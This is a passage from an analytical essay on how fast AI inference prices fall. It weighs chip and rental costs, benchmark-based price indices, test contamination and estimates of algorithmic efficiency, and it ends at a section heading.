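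Companies can get around much of this limit by serving many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token, so it spends more of its time calculating. Real services fall somewhere between the memory limit and the calculation limit, and the gap between them is growing. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, while memory speed per dollar grew only about 8%. If AI prices fall 10× in a year, dividing by the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar leaves 7.1×, while dividing by the growth in memory speed per dollar leaves 9.3×.

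Shorter numbers also reduce the data a chip must read from memory. Storing a model in 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts that data to a quarter. When memory reads limit speed, this software change can make the model run up to four times as fast, even on an old chip without 4-bit circuits.

Chip makers are also spending more on memory. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. So part of what buyers pay goes towards easing the memory bottleneck, which peak speed doesn't measure.

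### Nvidia's margin and in-house chips

The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch's series counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. Suppose two equally fast chips each cost $10,000 to make, and one company sells its chip for $40,000 while the other uses its own. The in-house chip delivers four times the performance per dollar, although it is no better technically.

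The gap in the real data is large. At the end of 2025, on a scale where an H100 is 1, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9, Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.3. The series doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better design and how much from leaving out a margin.

In-house chips have so far had little effect on average performance per dollar. In the last quarter of 2025, the two in-house chips accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of the computing power sold. Without them, the average would have been 2.18 instead of 2.32. But if more spending moves to in-house chips, the average will rise even without improvements to any chip.

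That rise counts as cheaper hardware for models that Google runs itself. Google's costs fall when it avoids Nvidia's margin, so the lower price is the right one to use. But a customer who rents the same chip through Google's cloud also pays Google's margin, which the series leaves out.

### New chips, old chips and rent

The sales series gives the price of new chips, but AI companies also run models on older ones. Averaged over all chips sold since the start of 2023, performance per dollar was 1.61 at the end of 2025, compared with 2.32 for the latest purchases. This average rose 17% during 2024 and 55% during 2025. It catches up with new chips quickly because the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. Chips sold in 2025 account for 71% of the computing power sold over the three years.

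Rent is the best guide to the current cost of compute, because a company that uses its own chip gives up the rent it could have charged someone else. The price it originally paid for an old chip doesn't measure that cost. Rent does, however, also include electricity, the building and the owner's profit.

Chip rental prices fell during 2025. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the low point for one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October. Then demand from coding agents and from image and video generation outgrew supply, while higher memory prices made new servers more expensive and delayed some projects. By March 2026 the contract rate had risen 38% to $2.35.

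Rents kept rising through the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for Blackwell's B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it did at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 rents were still rising in late November.

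The rental price of an H100 depends heavily on the kind of contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*. An analyst has to measure a trend within a single series, because switching from the $1.70 contract rate to Amazon's rate would make rents appear to quadruple in a year.

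Posted prices also show little decline over a longer period. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price for a group of chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The providers in the sample changed, so the comparison is only rough.

Switching to newer chips doesn't avoid the increase. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour in October 2026 and its B200 rate from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at the new rate it costs about $3.74 to do the computing an H100 does in an hour. That is 17% less than the new H100 rate but only 3% less than the old one, so the price rise cancelled most of the saving from switching.

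When rents rise, the residual can be larger than the whole fall in AI prices. Suppose the price of a task falls 5× in a year while the rent for a unit of compute rises 38%. If the markup hasn't changed, the compute needed for the task must have fallen by 5 × 1.38 = 6.9×. Using Epoch's 1.49 instead gives 5 / 1.49 = 3.4×, so the choice of hardware price changes the estimate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about two.

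Falling rents have the opposite effect. Amazon's 44% cut alone lowered the price of an H100-hour by a factor of about 1.8, well above the full-year factor of 1.49 in the sales series. Gundlach and colleagues used AI prices through November 2025, when rents were near their low. Some of what they attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from cheaper rent.

Market rents also don't apply equally to all buyers. SemiAnalysis describes AI labs signing four- or five-year contracts for large clusters, and some customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they agreed two or three years earlier. If a company keeps the same chips at the same rent, its hardware hasn't become cheaper, so any fall in its AI prices has to come from better algorithms, fuller use of its chips or a smaller margin.

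## The price of a fixed level of AI performance

The residual depends even more on how fast AI prices fall. Published estimates range from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 900 per year, mostly because they track different prices.

### Tokens, answers and subscriptions

The most visible price is the list price per million tokens. Companies usually charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes, so analysts have to combine the two. For a model priced at $1 for input and $10 for output, Appenzeller's simple average would be $5.50. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assumes three input tokens per output token, which would give $3.25. The choice has little effect on the trend if both prices fall at similar rates. List prices leave out discounts for large contracts, for input the model has seen before and for jobs that can wait.

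A bigger problem is that models use very different numbers of tokens. Suppose model A costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs 2 cents. Model B costs $4 per million but uses 6,000 tokens per answer because it reasons at length, so an answer costs 2.4 cents. B is 60% cheaper per token but 20% more expensive per answer. The two would cost the same per answer if B used 5,000 tokens.

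Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models on similar tasks. An open-weight model may therefore need a token price as low as one quarter of a closed model's to cost the same per task.

A single model can have several prices per answer, because buyers can often choose how much reasoning it does while the price per token stays the same. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) treats each reasoning setting as a separate service. According to the paper, Chen and colleagues showed that listed and actual costs diverge, but they ran each model at one setting and analysed cost separately from quality.

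Wrong answers also cost money, so *Cost-of-Pass* proposes measuring the expected cost of one correct solution. If attempts are independent and the buyer can recognise a correct answer, this is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, a correct answer costs 2.5 cents from A and 4 cents from B, so B is 60% more expensive by this measure. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* similarly argues for counting the cost of each successful task, including retries and human review. The arithmetic is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in the argument because it sells expensive models.

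Many consumers don't pay by the token. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post, quotes Ethan Ding describing start-ups that plan around customers who won't pay more than $20 a month. The fee can stay at $20 for years while the company changes the models, the usage limits and the amount of reasoning behind it. If $20 covers 1,000 answers, each costs the customer 2 cents, or 1 cent if the company doubles the limit. The company's cost per answer can rise even as token prices fall, if its models use more tokens per answer to reason. The monthly fee reflects neither change, so it can't be used to track the price of a fixed level of performance unless someone records what the subscription included each month.

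### Why the early estimates differ so much

The early estimates tracked the token price of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. Appenzeller's figure of 10× a year was for a score of 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a score of 83, the price fell 62× between March 2023 and November 2024, which is about 12× a year.

Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* reported that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold in about two years. Epoch AI's data appear to include the same comparison. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B matched its MMLU score for $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 21× a year, twice Appenzeller's rate, although both series end at nearly the same price.

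The starting dates explain most of the difference. Appenzeller starts with GPT-3 at $60 in November 2021, and its price fell only threefold over the next year. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2, a further tenfold drop. The Stanford figure includes that drop but not the slow year before it.

Epoch AI's own 2025 estimates across six benchmarks ranged from 9× to 900× a year. The table shows three of its series, with annual rates calculated from the trend lines Epoch fitted to the prices.

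| Level of performance | First price per million tokens | Last price | Time between them | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a programming test | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | about 9× |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | about 40× |
| GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | about 900× |

All three series end with Microsoft's Phi 4 at the same price, and differ only in where they start and how long they run. In the third series, the price fell about 62× in seven months. The 900× figure comes from assuming that the price would keep falling at that pace for a full year, to less than a cent per million tokens. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

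The trend lines also add some uncertainty. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the first and last prices alone imply a fall of 27× a year. The fitted line gives 40× because it starts at $53, above the actual first price, and ends at $0.08, below the actual last price.

### Emberson and Roodman's price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measures the price of fixed performance per benchmark question instead of per token. A model that uses many tokens to reason is therefore not counted as cheap just because each token is cheap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this type of measure "expenditure at fixed score".

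The result depends on how thoroughly the researchers look for cheap ways to reach the score. Emberson and Roodman compared different models and reasoning settings, and simulated smaller token budgets, which make a model stop sooner. Suppose a model scores 90% using 10,000 tokens per question but would still score 75% using 2,000. Testing only the full budget would put the cost of a 75% score five times too high.

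*Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, lists the five benchmarks. The two mathematics benchmarks are OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American school competition, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPQA Diamond tests science. The other two are chess puzzles and puzzles from a game that Epoch doesn't name.

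The table gives the results as reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report.

| | Fall per quarter | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| A level of performance when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75× |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

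A fall of 47% leaves 53% of the price, and after four such quarters about 8% is left, or one thirteenth.

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached it for about $0.30 per question, and just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004. The cost fell 725-fold by their unrounded figures, or about 80-fold a year. The two costs alone don't show how much of the saving came from cheaper tokens and how much from using fewer.

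The 75% in the example is a score adjusted for guessing. The questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and Emberson and Roodman count the score from there. A score of 75% is three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%, or 81.25% correct. The starting date that Roodman and Bye give, 31 January 2025, is doubtful because that is when OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model than o3. If the $0.30 is for the full o3, which came out in April, the price fell even faster.

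According to the summary, prices have fallen 13× a year for five years, but the evidence for the first two years is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the measured data begin in 2023 and that the earlier part of the curve comes from extrapolation and outside research. According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman caution that they have only three years of data and that there are other reasonable ways of averaging, so the figures aren't exact.

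They also compare AI with older technologies. The price of computing fell by 1.51× a year between 1940 and 2001, close to the 1.49× in Epoch's recent chip sales data. They describe AI prices as falling six times faster. This compares the logarithms of the rates, so it means that AI gets as much cheaper in one year as computing did in about six.

### Price falls slow with age

The price decline slows from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years. If it slows steadily, a newly reached level of performance gets about 37× cheaper in its first year and 9× cheaper in its second. By the end of the second year, the price is falling at a rate of 4.7× a year.

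This pattern is an average and is clear in only three of the five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. If so, some of the early fall in price is a shrinking markup, but the report doesn't test this. There may also be an engineering reason, since a model that only just reaches a score may need its longest reasoning to do so, while a slightly better successor can reach it with far fewer tokens.

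The average rate of price decline depends on how old the performance levels in the sample are, which probably explains part of the wide range in Epoch's 2025 estimates. The 900× series covers only the first seven months after GPT-4o set its level, while the series for GPT-3's level on MMLU covers almost three years and falls by about 12× a year.

No single rate suits every forecast. The fast early rate is appropriate for predicting how soon today's best performance will be affordable. For a company that already runs a routine service on a two-year-old level of performance, 4.7× is a better guide than 13×, and 75× would be badly wrong.

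### Models tuned to the tests

Training on the test, which Appenzeller warned about, can lower the price of reaching a score without lowering the price of other work. It has already undermined at least one important benchmark. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on AI testing, reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in February 2026. OpenAI's audit had found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later because about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

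Zhu's study shows how much tuning could distort a price trend. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimates how fast token prices fell for models at the same point on that scale. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of these for leaked questions, and six had patterns consistent with leaks, although other differences between older and newer models could also explain those patterns.

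Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the gaps between their estimated capabilities, which a price index depends on. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the benchmarks reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32%. With the study's main method, the estimate dropped from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

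The unnamed game in Emberson and Roodman's report is the best evidence against this objection, because developers can't easily prepare a model for a game they can't identify. It is one of two games among the five benchmarks, and the price fell 7× to 10× a year on both, so the price fell at least 7× a year even on a test that would be very hard to target. General practice with puzzles may have helped, but that would be a real improvement in solving puzzles.

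Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also concludes that tuning alone can't explain the fall in prices. Prices fell roughly twice as fast for mathematics as for games, and tuning may explain part of that difference. But developers have also worked hard to make models better at mathematics, so the difference doesn't measure tuning.

The secret game can't show that solving puzzles resembles useful work. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the price of finished work also includes retries, software to check the output and a person to approve it, and that this price probably falls much more slowly. Suppose a task needs $1 of AI and $4 of human checking. If the AI gets 13× cheaper, the buyer's total drops from $5 to about $4.08, or 18%. But the compute needed to produce the answer, which is what matters for algorithmic efficiency, may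 still have fallen a great deal.

### Buyers who stay with one model

A fixed-performance price is what a buyer pays by always switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. Real customers often don't switch, partly because they have to test a new model before they can rely on it. Staying with the same model can be expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost.

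In Zhu's data, customers who kept using the same model saw its list price fall by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The data contain 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, collected mostly from archived web pages.

To hold quality constant across different models, Zhu fits this equation to the prices:

*log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect*

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects track how the price of equal capability changes over time. By this measure, token prices fell 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money.

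The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's index fell 1.7× a year, far less than 13×, partly because it covers the whole market and gives every listing about the same weight, including expensive models that few people use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell 7× a year without weights and about 22× when each model was weighted by the tokens it processed. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that buyers were moving towards better-value models.

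Weighting explains only part of the difference. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what Emberson and Roodman did. The lowest token price fell only 1.6× a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3× for those in the top quarter. These results start from just 14 and 7 models, but both are still far below 13×.

Fewer tokens per answer could explain the difference. If prices fell 2.3× a year per token and 13× a year per question on the same tasks, models would have to use nearly six times fewer tokens per question each year. Zhu's data can't confirm this, because they include token counts from only one point in time, the summer of 2026, and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices. An earlier version of the paper reported a result for the price per task, but Zhu has withdrawn it.

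For now, an analyst has to choose the series that fits the question. Zhu's broad index is better for measuring inflation, since it covers the range of models on sale. The lowest price for reaching a given score is more useful for estimating algorithmic efficiency, because it reflects the best available methods. Using the broad index to estimate efficiency would count customers' reluctance to switch as slow technical progress.

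### Cheap models and flagships

The price of a company's best model follows a different trend from the price of a fixed level of performance. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 62 token prices from 2020 to 2026 into three groups and estimated how long prices in each group took to halve.

| Group | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Annual factor | Variation explained by the trend |
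|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 19% |
| Mid-range | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 3% |

Du concludes that flagship prices do not decline steadily, because the trend explains so little of their variation. The fit is weak even in the other two groups.

Du's method also makes falling prices harder to see. The groups are defined by price, so a flagship model whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship group and no longer lowers its average. The paper also applies these limits inconsistently, since its example of a mid-range trend starts with GPT-4 at $30, six times the group's upper limit. Du doesn't hold quality constant, so the results are compatible with a much faster fall in the price of a fixed score.

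Appenzeller noticed in 2024 that OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 when it became publicly available three years earlier. Companies tend to keep the price of their top model high and improve what it can do.

Competition can temporarily erase the price premium for reasoning models. Du finds that, on average, they cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models, but the quarterly figures range from about half the price of other models to 83 times as much. The low figure comes from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1.

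A customer who always buys the best model may pay more for each answer even as the price of each fixed level of performance falls. At $60 per million tokens, a 200-token answer from GPT-3 cost 1.2 cents. If o1 used 5,000 tokens to reason through a harder question, the answer cost 30 cents at the same rate.

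## Dividing out hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* is the main published attempt to separate the effects of hardware, markups and algorithms on AI prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, used open-weight models to limit the effect of competition, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3× a year.

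### From old web pages to a price trend

Artificial Analysis publishes current token prices but not a price history. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used Internet Archive copies of its pages to collect prices from April 2024 onward. For each model, they took the lowest input price and the lowest output price that any provider offered. Epoch AI had already run many of these models on benchmarks and counted the tokens they used, so the researchers could multiply tokens by prices to get the cost of each test. For example, if a model reads 0.2 million tokens at $1 per million and writes 1 million at $3 per million, the test costs $3.20.

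A model whose price changed appears in the data more than once. GPQA-Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has 21 prices for 19 models. The researchers left out price increases because these usually happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. This rule is reasonable, but it drops any genuine increases while keeping every price cut. It would be riskier with data from 2026, when chip rents rose.

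Models on sale in 2025 were also better than those on sale in 2024, so a simple average of prices would mix two trends. The researchers separated them with a regression:

*log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t*

Here *t* is the date in years, *b* measures how much more a better score costs, and *c* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score. With natural logarithms, a *c* of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 73% to 88% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because earlier research found that scores rise roughly in this way as compute grows.

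For their main results, they kept only models on the price-performance frontier, dropping any that an earlier model beat on both score and price. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell, before and after the hardware adjustment. AIME is the mock mathematics competition that Epoch AI also used.

| Benchmark and models | Data points | Yearly price fall | 90% interval | After hardware adjustment |
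|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, all frontier models | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7× |
| GPQA-Diamond, open-weight frontier models | 35 | 4.6× | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2× |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open-weight models | 72 | 1.2× | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.85× |
| AIME, all frontier models | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2× |
| AIME, open-weight frontier models | 30 | 4.7× | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3× |
| AIME, all open-weight models | 55 | 2.7× | 1.4 to 5.2 | 1.9× |
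| SWE-bench Verified, all frontier models | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32.2 | 3.3× |

The figure of about 3× comes from the open-weight frontier models, with adjusted intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. Even these wide intervals may be too narrow, because the regression treats several prices for the same model as independent evidence. The SWE-bench interval does not rule out a rise in prices, and Epoch AI had tested too few open-weight models on that benchmark to estimate their trend separately.

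The rate of decline also differs greatly between levels of performance. When the researchers grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond score, the lowest price fell about 31× a year in the top group and only 1.7× in the bottom one. They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI later found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance, which would produce the same pattern.

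Most of these rates are far below the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range of 9× to 900×. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they counted all the tokens a model uses, their data start a year or more later, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### Predicting price or predicting score

The result also depends on which variable the regression predicts. A separate analysis in the same paper predicts a model's score from its price and date. Among the GPQA-Diamond frontier models, a tenfold higher price went with a gain of 0.57 on the logit scale, and a year of progress at a constant price went with a gain of 0.68. A year of progress therefore matched the gain from a price about 16× higher (10^(0.68 ÷ 0.57)). (The paper doesn't state the base of its price logarithm, but natural logarithms would contradict its other results.) On AIME, the same calculation gives about 29×,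 compared with 11.7× in the table.

Both methods use the same models but treat the scatter in the data differently. A regression attributes all the scatter to the variable it predicts, which weakens the estimated link between price and score. When it predicts price, it underestimates how much a better score normally costs, so it adjusts too little for newer models' higher scores and underestimates how fast prices fell. When it predicts score, it overestimates the rate of decline. If the scatter were only measurement error, the true rate would lie between the two estimates.

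Zhu's market-wide index has a similar weakness. It shows prices falling 2.4× a year, but 1.7× after the study's main adjustment for errors in measured capability.

### What open-weight models remove

Rival hosts can undercut one another, so the lowest price of an open-weight model should stay close to the cost of serving it. If it does, open-weight prices fall only because hardware and algorithms improve. If prices across all models fall faster than open-weight prices, part of that fall then comes from competition.

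On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell only 1.15 times as fast for all frontier models as for open-weight ones (5.3 ÷ 4.6), but on AIME they fell 2.5 times as fast. Competition alone is unlikely to explain such different ratios. Companies charge the same price per token for science and mathematics questions, so a shrinking markup should lower the cost of both tests by about the same proportion. Closed models may have become more efficient at mathematics than open-weight models did, in which case the open-weight control removes some real technical progress along with the markups. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two AIME intervals overlap.

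The effect of competition is clearer among models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA-Diamond. Closed models in that range suddenly became much cheaper, with no matching price drop among open-weight models.

The control also assumes that the lowest open-weight price tracks the cost of running the model. A reader of an earlier version of the study questioned this, and the researchers replied that they knew of no direct data. They agreed that many hosts set prices for fast service, which costs more because each chip serves fewer users at once. Choosing the cheapest host reduces this problem, but if even the cheapest hosts moved towards faster service, their prices would fall more slowly than the models' efficiency improved.

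### Models off the frontier

Prices appear to fall much more slowly when open-weight models that are off the frontier are included. The annual rate of decline drops from 4.7× to 2.7× on AIME and from 4.6× to 1.2× on GPQA-Diamond, where it is slower than the fall in hardware prices alone. Adjusting for hardware lowers the GPQA-Diamond figure to 0.85×. Taken literally, this means open-weight models needed about 18% more compute each year to reach the same score, although the interval of 0.4 to 1.7 also allows for moderate progress.

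Gundlach and colleagues explain this result by noting that the frontier for a benchmark contains models that happen to do well on that benchmark for their price, while developers have many other goals, such as fast answers or better programming. A model built for programming can look overpriced on a science test without being inefficient at its intended work, so they don't conclude that algorithms got worse. The earlier version of their paper adds that companies release some models for prestige or research, with little concern for running costs.

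The frontier filter also makes prices appear to fall faster than they do. Suppose companies release ten equally good models, one after another, at random prices between $1 and $10. The filter keeps a model only if it is cheaper than all the earlier ones, so the prices that remain always fall, even without technical progress. The effect is weaker in the real data because the filter also keeps expensive models with better scores.

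The frontier is still the better sample for estimating algorithmic efficiency, since older, better methods remain available when someone releases an inefficient new model. But the 3× figure describes improvement in the best models on each test, and the typical open-weight model improved much more slowly.

### Checking the hardware adjustment

Rahman's 30% figure is a yearly gain in performance per dollar, according to both the notes on Rahman's method and Epoch AI, which describes leading chips as becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. The paper's multiplier of 0.70 treats this gain as a 30% fall in price. The correct adjustment with this source is to divide by 1.3.

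Multiplying by 0.70 is the same as dividing by 1.43, which amounts to assuming that performance per dollar grows 43% a year. For open-weight frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, dividing the 4.6× price fall by the source's own figure of 1.3 leaves 3.5×. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2×, and dividing by 1.49, the factor from Epoch AI's newer sales data, leaves 3.1×. The paper's mistake happens to bring its result closer to the one from the newer data.

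The choice of dates affects the estimate more than the mistake does. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar rose from 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024 to 2.32 in the last quarter of 2025, or 78% a year, over roughly the period the AI prices cover. Dividing 4.6 by 1.78 leaves 2.6×. This probably overcorrects for hardware, because hosts were still running many older chips, but it suggests that 3× could be slightly high.

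Peak speed may also understate how much new hardware helps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of rated compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of that gain may come from better software, which belongs in the residual, but any part from faster memory or better connections between chips counts as hardware.

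### The earlier version with current prices

In the earlier version, posted on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared models by release date but used the prices that hosts charged in mid-2025, so they didn't have to divide out hardware progress. Old and new models were running on the same generation of hardware, so better hardware couldn't explain the differences between their prices. If an old model costs $1 and an equally good new one costs 10 cents on the same day, the tenfold saving must come from something else.

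They grouped open-weight models by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The lowest price per token fell between 7× and 28× a year depending on the group, with a geometric mean of 11.8×. A regression that also included models without record-low prices gave only 3× to 4×. They summarised the results as 3× to 10× a year.

The later estimate of 3× is therefore at the bottom of the earlier range. Prices per token don't account for the longer answers of reasoning models, so the earlier estimates may have been too high. Current prices also overstate progress. Cheap hosts often drop old models and the remaining hosts charge more, so the old models look more expensive than they were. Archived prices avoid this, but they reintroduce hardware progress, so the later version has to divide it out.

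The forum post also defines algorithmic progress broadly, to include storing numbers in fewer bits and scheduling users' requests more efficiently, even when the model does just as many calculations. The post separates improvements that reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token from those that make each parameter cheaper to run. The researchers also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. An average of the two may therefore overstate the saving on reasoning, where most of the tokens are output.

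### The same division with 2026 prices

Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the price of fixed performance falls 13× a year gives a much larger residual. Dividing by the 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar leaves 8.7× a year. In natural logarithms, hardware accounts for 16% of the fall (0.40 of 2.56) and everything else for 84%. Across the 90% interval for the hardware gain, the residual ranges only from 7.8× to 9.6×.

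The 8.7× is an upper-end estimate of algorithmic progress, because it excludes the effect of cheaper hardware but not the effect of competition. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score with any model, closed or open-weight. The 13× therefore includes any price drop that occurred because rivals competed away an early premium. Companies selling below cost would raise the figure further.

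Comparing price declines for open-weight models and all frontier models in *The Price of Progress* gives a rough idea of how much competition might matter. Open-weight prices fell 0.87 times as fast as those of all frontier models on GPQA-Diamond and 0.40 times as fast on AIME. Multiplying the 8.7× by these ratios gives 7.5× and 3.5×. The two studies cover different periods and models, so these numbers only illustrate the possible size of the correction.

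Falling markups are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 8.7× and 3.2×. The ratio of price to cost would have to shrink by a factor of 2.7 each year, or about 20 over three years. A company could do that only by first charging 20 times its costs and later selling at cost, or by ending well below cost. Differences in method probably explain some of the gap, since Emberson and Roodman also searched for cheaper reasoning settings and simulated smaller token budgets.

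### Price series matter more than hardware rates

The next table divides several measures of falling AI prices by the same three hardware factors. An entry below 1 means prices fell more slowly than the hardware factor alone would predict.

| Price series | Yearly fall | Divided by 1.3 | Divided by 1.43 | Divided by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13× | 10.0× | 9.1× | 8.7× |
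| AIME, all frontier models | 11.7× | 9.0× | 8.2× | 7.8× |
| GPQA-Diamond, all frontier models | 5.3× | 4.1× | 3.7× | 3.6× |
| GPQA-Diamond, open-weight frontier models | 4.6× | 3.5× | 3.2× | 3.1× |
| Zhu's market-wide index | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open-weight models | 1.2× | 0.93× | 0.85× | 0.81× |

Raising the hardware factor from 1.3 to 1.49 lowers each residual by 13%, while changing the price series can move the residual from below 1× to 10×. Rents vary more than chip prices. An analyst who used rents could get hardware factors from about 0.7, when rents rose 38%, to 1.8, after Amazon's 44% cut, but that range would change the residual by a factor of only about 2.5.

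Efforts to improve these estimates should therefore focus mainly on AI prices: which models to include, how to measure their quality and whether to count every token they use. Better data on hardware prices would help much less, except when rental prices swing sharply.

The choice can decide the outcome of a forecast. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with no increase in chips or human researchers. In the model, AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough for this to happen, and each doubling of total research effort has to at least double efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times per doubling of effort, barely above the threshold of 1.

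That estimate gives half its weight to the 3.2× from GPQA-Diamond and the other half to three estimates of progress in training. Tadepalli criticizes the 3.2× because it comes from few open-weight models over a short period. The paper also gives the hardware part as about 1.3× a year, although Gundlach and colleagues effectively divided by 1.43.

Correcting that mismatch would raise Tadepalli's 1.07 to 1.12, and using the newer hardware factor of 1.49 would lower it to 1.04. Both values are just above the threshold. Replacing 3.2× with the 8.7× from Epoch AI's prices would raise the 1.07 to 1.65, while using the 0.85× for all open-weight models would lower it to 0.29. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than all other inputs combined.

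### Why the best models still cost more

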